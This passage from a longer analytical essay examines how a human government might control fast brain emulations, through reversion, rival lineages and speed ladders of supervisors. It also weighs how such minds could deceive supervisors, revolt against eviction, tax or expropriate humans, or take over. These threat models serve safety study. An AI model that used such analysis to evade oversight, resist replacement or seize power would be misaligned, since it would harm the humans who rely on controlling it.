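Tests show what an official is like on the first day. To keep the official that way, the government could use reversion, Shulman's method of regularly replacing a working copy with a fresh one.

| Time served before replacement | Clock time at s = 1,000 | Clock time at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One subjective day | 86 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| One subjective month | 43 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
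| One subjective year | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| Ten subjective years | 3.7 days | 5.3 minutes |

A timer can carry out the replacement, so it doesn't matter that humans are slow. The saved state need not deteriorate. Forethought argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years with almost no chance of a mistake. If the same is true of a stored mind, the twelve-thousandth copy would be exactly as loyal as the first. At s = 1,000, with a replacement every subjective month, that copy would take up its post after about a year of clock time.

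The replacement would also be as easy to fool as the original officer. Suppose a fraudster found an argument that corrupted the officer in three weeks. The replacement would arrive a week later with no memory of the conversation, but residents would remember what they had learned about the police, and the fraudster could use the same argument again. Reversion stops small changes from building up over the years, but it doesn't fix weaknesses already in the saved state.

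The officer would lose useful knowledge too. A detective who had spent a month learning how a firm hides its profits would have to leave notes for a successor. If the successor needed two days to read them, the police would spend about 7 per cent of their time catching up. A disaffected officer could also use the notes to influence the next one, so somebody would have to check them.

Over longer periods, an officer's saved state would go out of date. Six months of clock time is 500 years to kilo-ems, which think a thousand times faster than humans. An officer restored in July from a state saved in January would not know the laws, the slang or most of the crimes, much like a constable from Henry VIII's time in modern London.

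The government would therefore have to update the saved state. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman suggested that earlier versions of an emulation could test how learning had affected the values of later ones. The government could train a copy, have its predecessors examine it and then ask a human to approve it as the new standard. With one update per subjective year, a human would have 8.8 hours for each decision at a thousand times human speed, or about one work shift, but only 32 seconds at a million times.

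Even at the lower speed, a human would approve about a thousand updates a year. If each one shifted the official's loyalties by slightly less than the tests could detect, all of them would pass, and the thousandth version might have little in common with the first. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would help, but the original would know nothing about the centuries in between and might mistake ordinary adaptation for disloyalty.

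Hanson also objects on Overcoming Bias that copies adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind that has learned everything they learned. A government that insisted on a single version would have an official who was fairly good at every task but worse at each than a specialist, and its police would innovate less. It could instead keep separate saved states for detectives, judges and tax inspectors, but it would have to test and update each one.

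### Rival lineages

Shulman's plan for enforcing treaties, in which inspectors copied from each side's officials watch one another, could also work inside one country. The government would recruit its police from several unrelated people and mix their copies in every team. Any officer could raise an alarm, which would have to trigger an automatic pause, because six weeks would pass for the kilo-ems if a human took an hour to answer.

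Suppose three lineages (a lineage is a group of copies descended from one person) each have a 5 per cent chance of turning against the government. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three turn is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

Several of Hanson's predictions suggest that the lineages would not stay so separate. He thinks emulations would trust other copies of the same person more than people now trust their families, and that favouritism among copies would be a serious problem. He also expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand highly productive people, which means many officers would have copies among the residents. A government could forbid officers to investigate their own copies, but it would be harder to stop different lineages from making deals. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of lineages might dominate politics.

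The lineages would need a reason to remain rivals. The government could promise that a lineage which exposed a plot would take over the plotters' jobs. This promise would also reward false accusations, and a human court would be too slow to tell which were true.

### A ladder of speeds

Mutual watching does not narrow the speed gap between the ministers and the police. The government could divide that gap into smaller ones by appointing officials at intermediate speeds. Hanson expects each standard speed to be about eight times the one below it. With steps of that size, humans would supervise officials who think about eight times faster than they do, those officials would supervise others at about 64 times human speed, and so on. Each supervisor's working day would cover eight of a subordinate's, so a daily report would contain roughly a week's work.

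The number of steps is small:

8⁴ = 4,096 and 8⁷ = 2,097,152

Four steps are enough to pass a thousand times human speed, and seven to pass a million. Suppose each link holds with probability 0.95, meaning that the supervisors at that step notice and stop any serious disloyalty just above them in speed. If the links are independent, the probability that the whole chain holds is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 for four steps, and 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 for seven

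The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration. For the whole chain to have a 99 per cent chance of holding, each link would need a probability of about 0.9975 if there are four links, or 0.9986 if there are seven.

A ladder of this kind would reverse the usual hierarchy, because supervisors would run slower than their subordinates. In an Overcoming Bias post about fast bosses, Hanson gives a further reason for leaders to run faster than their subordinates: a faster mind can out-think a slower one in any important argument or negotiation. When two emulations of different speeds meet, the slower one, which on the ladder is always the supervisor, would be easier to read, and the faster one would be better at hiding its feelings. Fast minds would also have higher status, so officials would take orders from people they looked down on.

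As a partial solution, Hanson mentions that an emulation can move to faster hardware for a meeting. A supervisor who normally ran at 64 times human speed could then question a subordinate at the subordinate's own speed. Only human supervisors can't do this, so they would have to oversee the first level of officials, who run eight times faster, at ordinary human speed. A careful human with good records could probably manage that.

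The ladder would not give humans more time to pay attention, however. In the hour that a minister spends reading a report, officials at 4,096 times human speed live through 171 days. Three layers of slower officials would decide what to leave out before news of those days reached the minister. Ministers would rely on each layer's judgement of the next and see very little of the fastest officials' work themselves.

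### When all the officials are copies of one person

Staffing the whole ladder with copies of one well-tested person would be cheapest. But the probabilities could not then be multiplied, because whatever corrupted one copy would probably corrupt the others.

If the copies either all stayed loyal or all turned, a ladder of any length would hold with probability 0.95, compared with 0.81 or 0.70 for unrelated officials. But failure in the remaining 5 per cent of cases would be much worse, because every step would break at once and nobody would be left to tell the humans. When a ladder of unrelated officials breaks at one step, loyal officials at other speeds may still notice and trigger a pause. For officials who watch one another, copying only increases the risk. If the three lineages were really one, the chance that all of them turned would rise from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20.

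In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky worried about emulations of smart people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". Nobody has run a human mind for centuries, let alone at high speed with a thousand identical colleagues, so nobody knows whether he is right. A government that used several lineages would have a chance of noticing when one began to behave strangely.

Unrelated officials can also share a weakness. They might all resent reversion, or all come to think that the residents deserve to rule themselves. If there were a 1 per cent chance that such a shared motive would turn every lineage against the government, adding more lineages could not bring the risk below 1 per cent.

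### Whether copies would stay united

Hanson doubted from the start that copies would act as a unified group. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked in his published debate with Yudkowsky. He expected projects to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He also thought that learning to modify human nature substantially would take some time.

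Shulman disputed the premise that profit would guide the choice. He expected governments to take emulation out of private hands, and thought even a chief executive would prefer to copy close friends or relatives and test their loyalty afterwards. The copies would know that only their unity prevented a ruinous free-for-all, which would give them a reason to settle their quarrels. They could vote on disagreements and enforce the result on one another. He thought reversion could keep their values steady before anyone learned how to alter them.

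Hanson's later reply on Overcoming Bias is more careful than his remark about twins. He points out that evolution and culture have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time. If people could be made much more loyal without losing anything else, this would probably have happened already, so extra loyalty may reduce something else, such as mental agility. He also notes that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two officers who both want to protect the public may disagree about which of two suspects is dangerous.

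Whether copies would form factions probably depends on how long they have been apart. Twins have led separate lives since birth, so their fights are weak evidence of how two copies of an adult would behave three weeks after parting. Shulman has the better argument for officials who serve a month and then revert. But if officials keep their memories, two copies running at a thousand times human speed would have about a century of separate experience after five weeks of clock time, and the factions Hanson describes would then be quite likely.

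Disunity among officers would have some benefit for a human government. Officers who quarrelled would enforce the law unevenly, but they would also find it harder to organise a coup. If they were united enough to give every resident the same justice, they would also be united enough to seize power if they wanted to.

### A perfectly loyal police force

If the remedies work and the officials do exactly what the human government wants, the danger comes from the government itself. In 2008 Hanson imagined how "an economically powerful Stalin" might run an emulation project. Shulman answered that social democrats or libertarians might run one the same way if they thought the alternatives were worse. But he accepted that a group with noble intentions could gradually start keeping the world's resources for itself once it held global power.

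Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book about democracy and AI, points out that much of what restrains governments is not written in any constitution. Employees refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. Their refusal matters because a ruler needs them. Fisher argues that these restraints will disappear once machines staff the offices and the army, and that a commander could then take power without persuading anybody.

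Unlike Fisher's machines, emulated officials are human minds and could refuse orders. But a tyrant could use every method in this section to get officials who wouldn't. The staged situations that test whether a candidate takes bribes could also test whether the candidate would shoot at a crowd. Reversion would remove officers before they had time to develop doubts. An officer who regretted taking part in a massacre would be gone within a subjective month, along with the memory, and could never testify.

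Speed would make a takeover hard to resist. Police running at 2,000 times human speed could spend six subjective months planning the arrest of every judge and legislator in the country, all in a little over two hours of ordinary time. Voters and courts, which have stopped some human rulers, would hardly have begun to react.

A government could try to make its officials loyal to the constitution instead of the ruler, but they would then have to decide for themselves which orders were lawful. Officials independent enough to refuse a tyrant could also refuse an elected government, and slow humans might be unable to tell which was happening. A safer arrangement would divide control over the officials. One lineage could answer to the ministry, another to the courts and a third to the legislature, and nobody could copy or alter a saved state without permission from all three. Fisher proposes something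 similar for AI, with legislatures and courts using their own systems to keep up with an automated executive. The division would have to be in place before the fast police started work, because a ruler who already commanded them would not need to agree to it.

### The treatment of the officials

Making loyal officials also means testing, altering and deleting minds that may be conscious. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that in 2080 creates Emma, an emulation that combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its engineers repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. They also roll her back to her most productive states, and find that she does office work best when she believes she has just returned from a holiday.

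Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her: creation for others' purposes, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunted abilities and denial of any political voice. Even the first steps towards a loyal police force involve several of these. Staged bribes work only if they deceive the candidate, and reverting an officer to the last saved state destroys whatever the officer has become since then.

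Bradley and Saad argue that even if Emma's life is good on the whole, as the company might reply, a later benefit doesn't cancel a wrong, and one copy's pleasant life does nothing for the copies that the engineers deleted on the way. They also observe that if every developer reasoned, as the company might, that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, the developers would together create the race that each of them feared.

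Another reply is that engineers could make Emma want to serve. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would help, since she doesn't begin with that wish and the company has to instil it by the methods in question. Her consent wouldn't help either, because she can't agree in advance to the process that makes her agreeable, and she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her. They leave open whether an ethical method is possible, but they think developers should delay making such minds until they have found one.

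A government that copied a willing adult would be in a better position than Emma's makers, because the volunteer would exist before the copying and could read the terms, including the staged tests and the date of deletion. Overcoming Bias describes emulations accepting the terms of their lives in this way before anyone creates them. A volunteer who agreed to be deceived sometimes, without knowing when, would also come much closer to giving informed consent than Emma could.

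But consent normally includes the right to change one's mind, and reversion takes that away. If an officer decided after two weeks that the job was wrong, the government would replace that officer with an earlier self who did not yet think so, and on paper the police would never withdraw their consent.

Ten thousand officers running at 2,000 times human speed, each replaced by a fresh copy every subjective month, would mean 240 million deletions a year. Whether each deletion is a death or only the loss of a month's memories is disputed, and Hanson expects most emulations to take the milder view. A government that was unsure could instead retire its officers to very slow hardware, which he expects to be very cheap. But every retiree would still need enough memory to store a whole mind, so after one year the retired officers would need 24,000 times as much memory as the serving ones. Replacing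 officers every subjective year would cut deletions to 20 million a year, but would give each officer twelve times as long to drift.

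## Whether fast minds would keep laws that protect slow humans

Humans would not need a loyal fast police force if emulations had their own reasons to leave them in peace. The emulations would make and enforce laws at their own speed, and humans would live under the same laws and own shares, land and patents. Robin Hanson has long defended this kind of arrangement. Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that it would end in revolt or dictatorship.

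### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, Hanson describes asking his students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Hanson disagrees, and compares the question to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible pensioner would look for low prices, congenial company and little theft, not for short and sickly locals. If robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, he argues, humans could live comfortably on their investments, whatever the robots valued.

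His post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. Strangers need only be similar enough to use these methods, and emulations easily would be, because they would be copies of people who used them every day.

Hanson, quoted by Caplan at Econlib (2016), points out that humans would own everything from which the emulation economy grew. People today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have parents and friends who are pensioners. Hanson argues that emulations would have similar reasons for restraint if they shared courts, banks and governments with humans and kept many direct ties to them. He therefore recommends integrating the two groups' institutions. Emulations would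 also have to retire, and Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that they would move to slower speeds after a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, so a precedent for robbing the slow would threaten their own retirement.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes a way law could protect a minority without much empathy. Under a working law, a very large group commits in advance to siding with whoever is attacked, so plotters who want to rob a minority have to win over most of that group before anyone reports them. Even those who would profit have a reason to refuse, since one successful robbery makes the next easier to organise, and they might be the next victims. Many people think empathy explains this protection better than self-interest does. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson recalls giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only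 empathy stops others from killing them for their property.

The same post identifies a weakness. If an obvious line divides society in two, people on the stronger side can guess which side their neighbours will take, so the plotters hardly need to recruit anyone. The robbers can also tell themselves that it will happen only once, because no other line is as clear. A commenter on *Retiring Humans* made the same objection, noting that the difference between robots and humans is easy to organise around. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the line with many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, and warns strongly against giving the two groups separate laws.

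Many of the controls that would help a human government would also separate humans from emulations. A fenced-off territory, a narrow network link and a speed limit that applies only to emulations would protect humans from a sudden attack, but if these barriers failed, humans would have few friends and business partners on the other side. Even without the barriers, few kilo-ems would keep up a friendship with anyone as slow as a human, though a bank run by kilo-ems could easily hold human savings. The shared financial system therefore looks much more likely to last than personal ties, Hanson's other reason for restraint.

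### How long a law would have to last

Caplan's main objection at Econlib is that fast minds would have far more opportunities to change their minds. Suppose each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. Caplan puts the chance per human year at around 40 per cent, which implies about 100 generations a year:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If each generation of fast minds had a 0.5 per cent chance of repealing the laws that protect humans, and humans then lost everything, the risk would add up quickly. At a thousand times human speed, with a new generation every ten subjective years, the chance of this happening within one calendar year would be about 39 per cent. With 25-year generations, it would be 18 per cent, which is still alarming. At a million times human speed, with ten-year generations, humans would have an even chance of losing everything within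 about 12 hours.

The calculation assumes that the generations are independent, but they may not be. A law that had survived a hundred generations might be much harder to overturn than a new one. Hanson also told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the era of emulations might last only a year or two. On Caplan's figures, humans would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping their property for two years. To keep it after the era ended, they would also need whatever came next to respect it.

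For a 99 per cent chance of keeping their property for 50 years, humans would need the risk of losing it to stay below about two in a million per ten-year generation. No legal system has existed for long enough to show that this is possible. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. They conclude that human security requires an "ultra-stable peace".

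Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, and doubted that emulations would tolerate human owners "for more than a week of bio time". A week is 19 years to kilo-ems. His deadline seems too short at this speed, since slavery and serfdom lasted far longer than 19 years in many countries. But a human who hoped to live off investments would need the arrangement to last decades of clock time. His doubt is hard to dismiss at a million times human speed, because a week would then be longer than recorded history.

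### Shulman's argument about eviction

Yudkowsky didn't explain what would set off the revolt, but Shulman did in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection. He begins with Hanson's own forecast of near-subsistence wages, under which most emulations would own nothing and rent the machines they run on.

In such a market, a small advantage is enough to displace a whole lineage. Suppose an emulated programmer, Alice, costs $100 to run for a certain time and produces $100 worth of software. A new emulation, Bob, costs the same to run but produces 5 per cent more. As owners make more Bobs, competition lowers the price of software until Bob's output also sells for $100. Alice's output then sells for about $95, so she can't cover her running costs.

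Shulman imagines millions of copies of an emulation named Alice on one of Google's server farms, all experts in a programming language that has just gone out of fashion. Alice can't easily retrain, because an emulation living at subsistence level can't spare the thousands of hours of study. An investor can pay for one copy to learn a new skill and then duplicate the graduate, but most of the profit goes to the investor. The Alices know that the company will soon evict them, which means deletion for an emulation with no other hardware to run on. Shulman asks whether a close-knit group of millions would accept this without resisting.

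Evicted ems would have allies, since nearly every other lineage could expect the same treatment later. If a skill stayed useful for ten subjective years, kilo-ems in each trade would face a new wave of evictions every 3.7 days of clock time. Shulman argues that the ability to fight or win political battles depends more on numbers, skill and access to weapons than on legal ownership. The evicted ems would have all three and could use them to take capital from its owners, including humans.

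He concludes that owners would lose their property unless they could reliably make emulations obey to the point of self-sacrifice. But anyone who could make whole lineages of emulations submit to deletion could also use them to take over the world and set up a singleton, a single authority able to prevent any threat to its rule. On this argument, humans living peacefully off their shares would lose in both cases.

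Shulman had already argued in the same debate that self-interest would give emulations little reason to spare humans. A conqueror may let outsiders live to trade with them or tax their work, but human labour would be worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive. He added that most genocides of the past century involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson asked whether his opponents couldn't imagine a poor multitude that didn't immediately exterminate the rich few, and pointed out that war was rare and becoming rarer. But Shulman's case doesn't depend on war, since he noted that even the egalitarian redistribution modern states carry out peacefully would leave each human with too little to live on.

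### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the eviction argument in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, also in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection. He observed that people with an ordinary range of personalities have accepted slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of unproductive old people. Most societies where this happened were not totalitarian. In his view, the modern horror of such things is a luxury of rich societies.

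He also expected lenders to see the danger coming and take precautions. They could:

- fit hardware with devices that track and disable it when repossession is due
- introduce better models slowly, so that the losers don't all face eviction at once
- avoid housing copies together if they will become obsolete at the same time
- train each lineage for several jobs, so that it survives the loss of one
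- choose minds that have never revolted, even in simulated tests
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

Lenders might also have to guarantee a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world. But Hanson thought cultures that could avoid such guarantees with few revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage.

The historical examples show that people can accept terrible treatment, but slaves and serfs rarely thought faster than their masters or had better technical skills. The proposal to train each lineage for several jobs is more convincing. If copies of Alice worked in ten trades and one trade declined, many copies would lose their hardware, but the lineage would survive. Whether that would console them depends on what each copy wants to preserve. Hanson expects emulations to take the loss of a copy lightly, which is easier to believe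 of a copy that has lived for a day than of one that has spent 20 years making its own friends. The retirement guarantee depends on cheap memory, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one.

Shulman agreed in the comments that these methods could work, and said this supported his view that Hanson's scenario implies powerful means of control. Hanson replied that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record, as lenders and employers do now, fall far short of creating a world dictatorship. Who is right depends largely on whether control of the hardware stays divided. If thousands of lenders could each disable only their own tenants, emulations might obey the law without obeying any one ruler. But Shulman's conclusion would follow quite easily if a government or cartel gained the power to disable them all.

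The self-sacrificing groups of copies that Shulman later predicted pose another problem for Hanson. Their members might accept eviction more calmly, but Bostrom and Shulman note that threatening to punish them personally would not deter them. Courts would have to threaten the group's goals or punish whoever created it.

Human landlords also couldn't operate Hanson's precautions themselves, since emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could finish a revolt before the landlords read the alert. Fast emulations would have to collect the rents and carry out the evictions, while humans held shares in the firms. Caplan writes at Econlib that humans would then be "ultimately in charge", like shareholders today. Hanson, answering a reader's similar point in the comments, suggested considering how much control stockholders really have over public companies.

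### The Hanson-Hughes debate

Laws that limited competition among emulations could prevent many of these evictions. The bioethicist James Hughes argued for such laws in a 2006 email exchange with Hanson. Hughes had attacked Hanson's scenario in his book *Citizen Cyborg* as a dismal utopia for the elite, and Hanson objected that he had only been trying to make a forecast. In the journal version, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hughes proposed limits on copying, a 50-hour working week, collective bargaining, a basic income and a requirement that emulations spend at least 30 per cent of their processor time on themselves. He also wanted governments to slow the economy down if it began doubling every couple of weeks.

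Hanson denied being against regulation, and said economists usually analyse a lightly regulated world first because it is simpler. But he doubted that wage laws would hold. He imagined an emulation, John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Each worker costs $1 a year to run, but the legal wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the expense of hiding the computers, and none of his workers would complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in every country that could run an emulation efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance.

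Hughes was more hopeful about enforcement because surveillance was getting cheaper. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder with police officers would cost too much, but automatic tracking could do it cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the law enforced. Human voters would take far too long to decide this for kilo-ems, so the emulations would have to want the rules themselves. Some might, because a limit on new copies would protect the Alices from the Bobs.

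Emulations might also vote to tax humans. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, regardless of how many copies a person had or what they ran on. Hanson repeatedly asked him who would count as poor. Workers with millions of copies would be the poorest individuals, but all the copies of one worker, counted together as a lineage, would be among the richest. Humans would have much higher incomes than emulations, but some would struggle to cover what it costs to keep a human alive. A tax based only on income per head would therefore take from humans, and could leave some without enough to live on.

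### Who gets to vote

Under a rule of one vote per copy, anyone could win an election by making more voters. The hardware that runs one emulation at a thousand times human speed could instead run 1,000 voters at human speed.

Hanson judges that one vote per emulation "works badly", but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed (a kilo-em) would count as 1,000 humans, so splitting it into 1,000 human-speed copies would gain no votes. The table shows the effects of different voting rules in a territory with ten million humans and one million kilo-ems copied from 1,000 people.

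| Voting rule | Human votes | Emulation votes | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 10 million | 1 million | 91% |
| One vote per copy, after each kilo-em becomes 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 million | 1 billion | 1% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 10 million | 1 billion | 1% |
| One vote per original person | 10 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |

If the emulations ran a million times faster than humans, speed-weighted voting would leave humans with 0.001 per cent of the vote. The rule is partly fair, because a kilo-em experiences 1,000 years under the law for every year a human does. But it would also let whoever could pay for more hardware create more votes. Hanson accepts that it would require intrusive monitoring. Officials would have to record everyone's speed throughout the term, because an emulation could rent faster hardware on polling day.

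Allowing one vote per original person, shared among all of that person's copies, would formally keep humans in charge. But a million emulations copied from 1,000 people would have only 1,000 votes while doing nearly all the work, and they would have little reason to respect a parliament that ignored them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds control of property law and welfare payments once they were a huge majority. A basic income open to everyone would soon run out of money if recipients could copy themselves. If the state instead spent money where it did the most good, it might have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind. Hanson's retirees depend on property law, so equal treatment would give other people the legal power to ruin them. *Prefer Law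 to Values* acknowledges a similar worry about immigrants, who might vote to overturn the laws that let existing residents prosper.

In the exchange with Hanson, Hughes tentatively suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. In the territory above, humans would dominate the first and could lose the second to mass copying. If a law needed the approval of both, humans could block any bill to take their property. A veto suits slow voters because the existing law stays in force until they agree to change it. The veto would have to cover very few subjects, since each human debate could delay kilo-ems for centuries of their subjective time.

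Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate who can make such minds and how. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by creating them. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that two minds with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They allow the exception for practical reasons, although an illegal copy would lose political power because of somebody else's crime.

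### Safety without control

A right to vote or veto protects humans only while somebody enforces it. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", artificial minds built to enforce a treaty or constitution. Exact copying could keep them committed to minority rights indefinitely, but their loyalty would have to be manufactured, which is dangerous in any police force. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests a broader version, in which most of the digital population have very good lives and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. This would be more robust than a loyal police force among discontented residents, but it is very different from Hanson's forecast that emulations would work for near-subsistence wages.

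Such a population could be generous while giving up very little. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. The third option could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as the first, because the total would be so vast. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, 0.01 per cent of its output would exceed its entire original output after about 14 months.

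Humans might also be safer owning a small share of wealth. Emulations could become ten times richer by robbing humans if humans owned 90 per cent of all wealth, but would gain almost nothing if humans owned 0.01 per cent. Hanson expects the human share to fall while the total value of human property rises quickly, so the temptation would be greatest at the beginning, when humans owned nearly everything and shared institutions were new.

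A ruler who already controlled all the emulations could still rob humans without fear of being the next victim. The science-fiction writer David Brin, commenting on *Prefer Law to Values*, objected that a shared law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Humans would therefore be safest among many independent lineages that owned property and relied on the same courts. In those conditions, and with some luck, humans might well keep their property through a year or two of rule by kilo-ems.

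Protecting humans for a whole lifetime is much harder. Fifty years would be 50,000 subjective years for minds running at a thousand times human speed, and 50 million at a million times. Humans would be too slow to repair a law that began to fail. At ten times human speed, fifty years would be 500 subjective years, and there are at least some precedents for property rights lasting that long. A few Oxford colleges have held land for longer, but Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s, largely by Acts of Parliament, after they had held it for centuries.

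## What this implies for releasing uncontrolled emulations

A human government might still be able to decide whether to release fast emulations, even if it could not control them afterwards. Releasing emulations means letting them run, copy themselves and deal with the world when no authority can reliably locate them, pause them or hold them to the law. The simplest argument against a release is that the government could never reverse it.

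### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has four steps:

1. Once fast emulations are free, a human government cannot regain control of them.
2. A release is therefore irreversible.
3. Nobody should take an irreversible step that might end in disaster without first having the means to limit the damage.
4. The means of control must therefore exist before the release.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed and copying as the two reasons emulations might become very powerful. Both would also make them hard to recapture. If a free population doubled every month, officials would have to shut down half of it each month just to stop it growing. Hidden copies would be an even bigger problem. If officials had a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding all of them if there were 100, but only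 about one chance in 23,000 if there were 1,000.

Hidden copies matter less as long as one emulation needs thousands of chips, because officials can watch the data centres that could run them. A release becomes irreversible once the necessary hardware is cheap enough to hide, emulations can take over other people's computers, or copies reach a country that welcomes them.

An irreversible step can still be the right one. Parents can't undo a birth, and governments that freed slaves meant to free them for good. Whether to wait depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. For illustration, suppose a release is worth 100 if it goes well and costs 1,000 if it goes badly. Building controls first would use up a fifth of the benefit, but would limit the loss from a bad release to 50. If p is the chance of a bad release, the two choices are worth:

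release now = 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

controls first = 80 × (1 − p) − 50 × p

If the probability of disaster, p, is 10 per cent, releasing now is worth −10 and building controls first is worth 67. The two options are equal when p is about 2 per cent. Somebody who thinks a disaster is less likely than that could favour releasing now even if they accept that a release is irreversible.

The argument also assumes that waiting keeps the government's options open, which may not be true. A rival could release emulations first, or the government could use the ones it holds to make its own rule permanent. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes the present situation as unstable and lists four outcomes that would be stable: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled "intelligence explosion" of rapidly self-improving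 AI, and an uncontrolled one. Keeping emulations locked up might lead to totalitarianism as easily as releasing them might lead to one of the other outcomes. The irreversibility argument is therefore a good reason to build controls before a release, but not to let one government keep all emulations indefinitely.

### Would governments allow a private release?

In the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined companies competing to make emulations. One of them would start selling copies once an emulation cost much less than a human worker in some profession. He thought the company might need months or years to gain regulatory approval, so a government would have a chance to refuse it.

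Shulman thought a government would refuse to allow a private release. He argued that it would leave humans unable to earn a living wage without subsidies, make them a small and weak minority, and upset the balance of power between states. It might even cause their extinction. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would probably nationalise the company, which is why he made the comparison with privately owned nuclear missiles. The company's owners might also hesitate if they expected the release to overturn the economic system, because they could never spend the profits.

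Hanson replied that emulation was one more cost-saving technology, and that extinction was relevant only to people who already imagined a war. He suggested that expecting total war could cause it. James Miller, who also took part, answered that war is rare today mostly because it isn't profitable, and that people fight much more when it is. He noted that more than a third of men among the Yanomamö of Brazil die in warfare.

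Shulman denied that he thought peace was impossible. He argued that countries racing towards a technology that might let the winner take everything need either treaties backed by inspections or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

The history of AI gives some support to Hanson's view as a prediction about governments. Hundreds of billions of dollars are now going into AI, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, and governments have mostly left its development to private companies. But Shulman was predicting what leaders would do once they understood the consequences, and they might act differently after emulations began to replace most workers.

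Hanson's reply is weaker as a defence of release, because a government can lose control without a war. Thieves could enslave stolen copies, and emulations could lawfully vote to tax humans into poverty. Governments can also regulate most cost-saving technologies after they spread, as legislators did when they made factories safer over several decades. Unlike factory machines, fast emulations could study the legislators during such a delay. A law that arrived even a year late would give kilo-ems 1,000 subjective years to prepare for it.

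### Competition between territories

A government that refuses to release emulations may still have to live with those that another country releases. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman argues that regulation in one country could impose large economic costs that weaken it against less regulated rivals. When economies double within weeks, even a small difference in growth matters. If restraint costs a country a share c of its growth rate, and its rival's economy doubles n times, then:

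rival's advantage = 2^(c × n)

The table assumes that the two economies start at the same size and that the rival's doubles every month.

| Share of growth rate lost to restraint | Rival's advantage after one year | Rival's advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 64 times |
| 50% | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A country that allowed emulations but capped their speed might lose only a small share of its growth, because a cap doesn't reduce how much thinking its hardware can do in total. A country that banned emulations would lose nearly all of the extra growth they bring, and within months it would be too far behind to catch up.

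Shulman expects that other countries might then abandon their own regulations. If they did not, the less regulated country could spread its values, possibly by force, as it became more powerful. Hanson, who disagrees with Shulman on much else, also expects restraint to fail. He observes in the debate that older cultures at first found both farming and industry repugnant, but the few groups that adopted them "won so big" that they converted or displaced the rest.

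Superorganisms, Shulman's self-sacrificing groups of copies, would make this competition more dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would be terrified, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would see these losses as no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members. If its population could double every month, it would recover in about 100 days.

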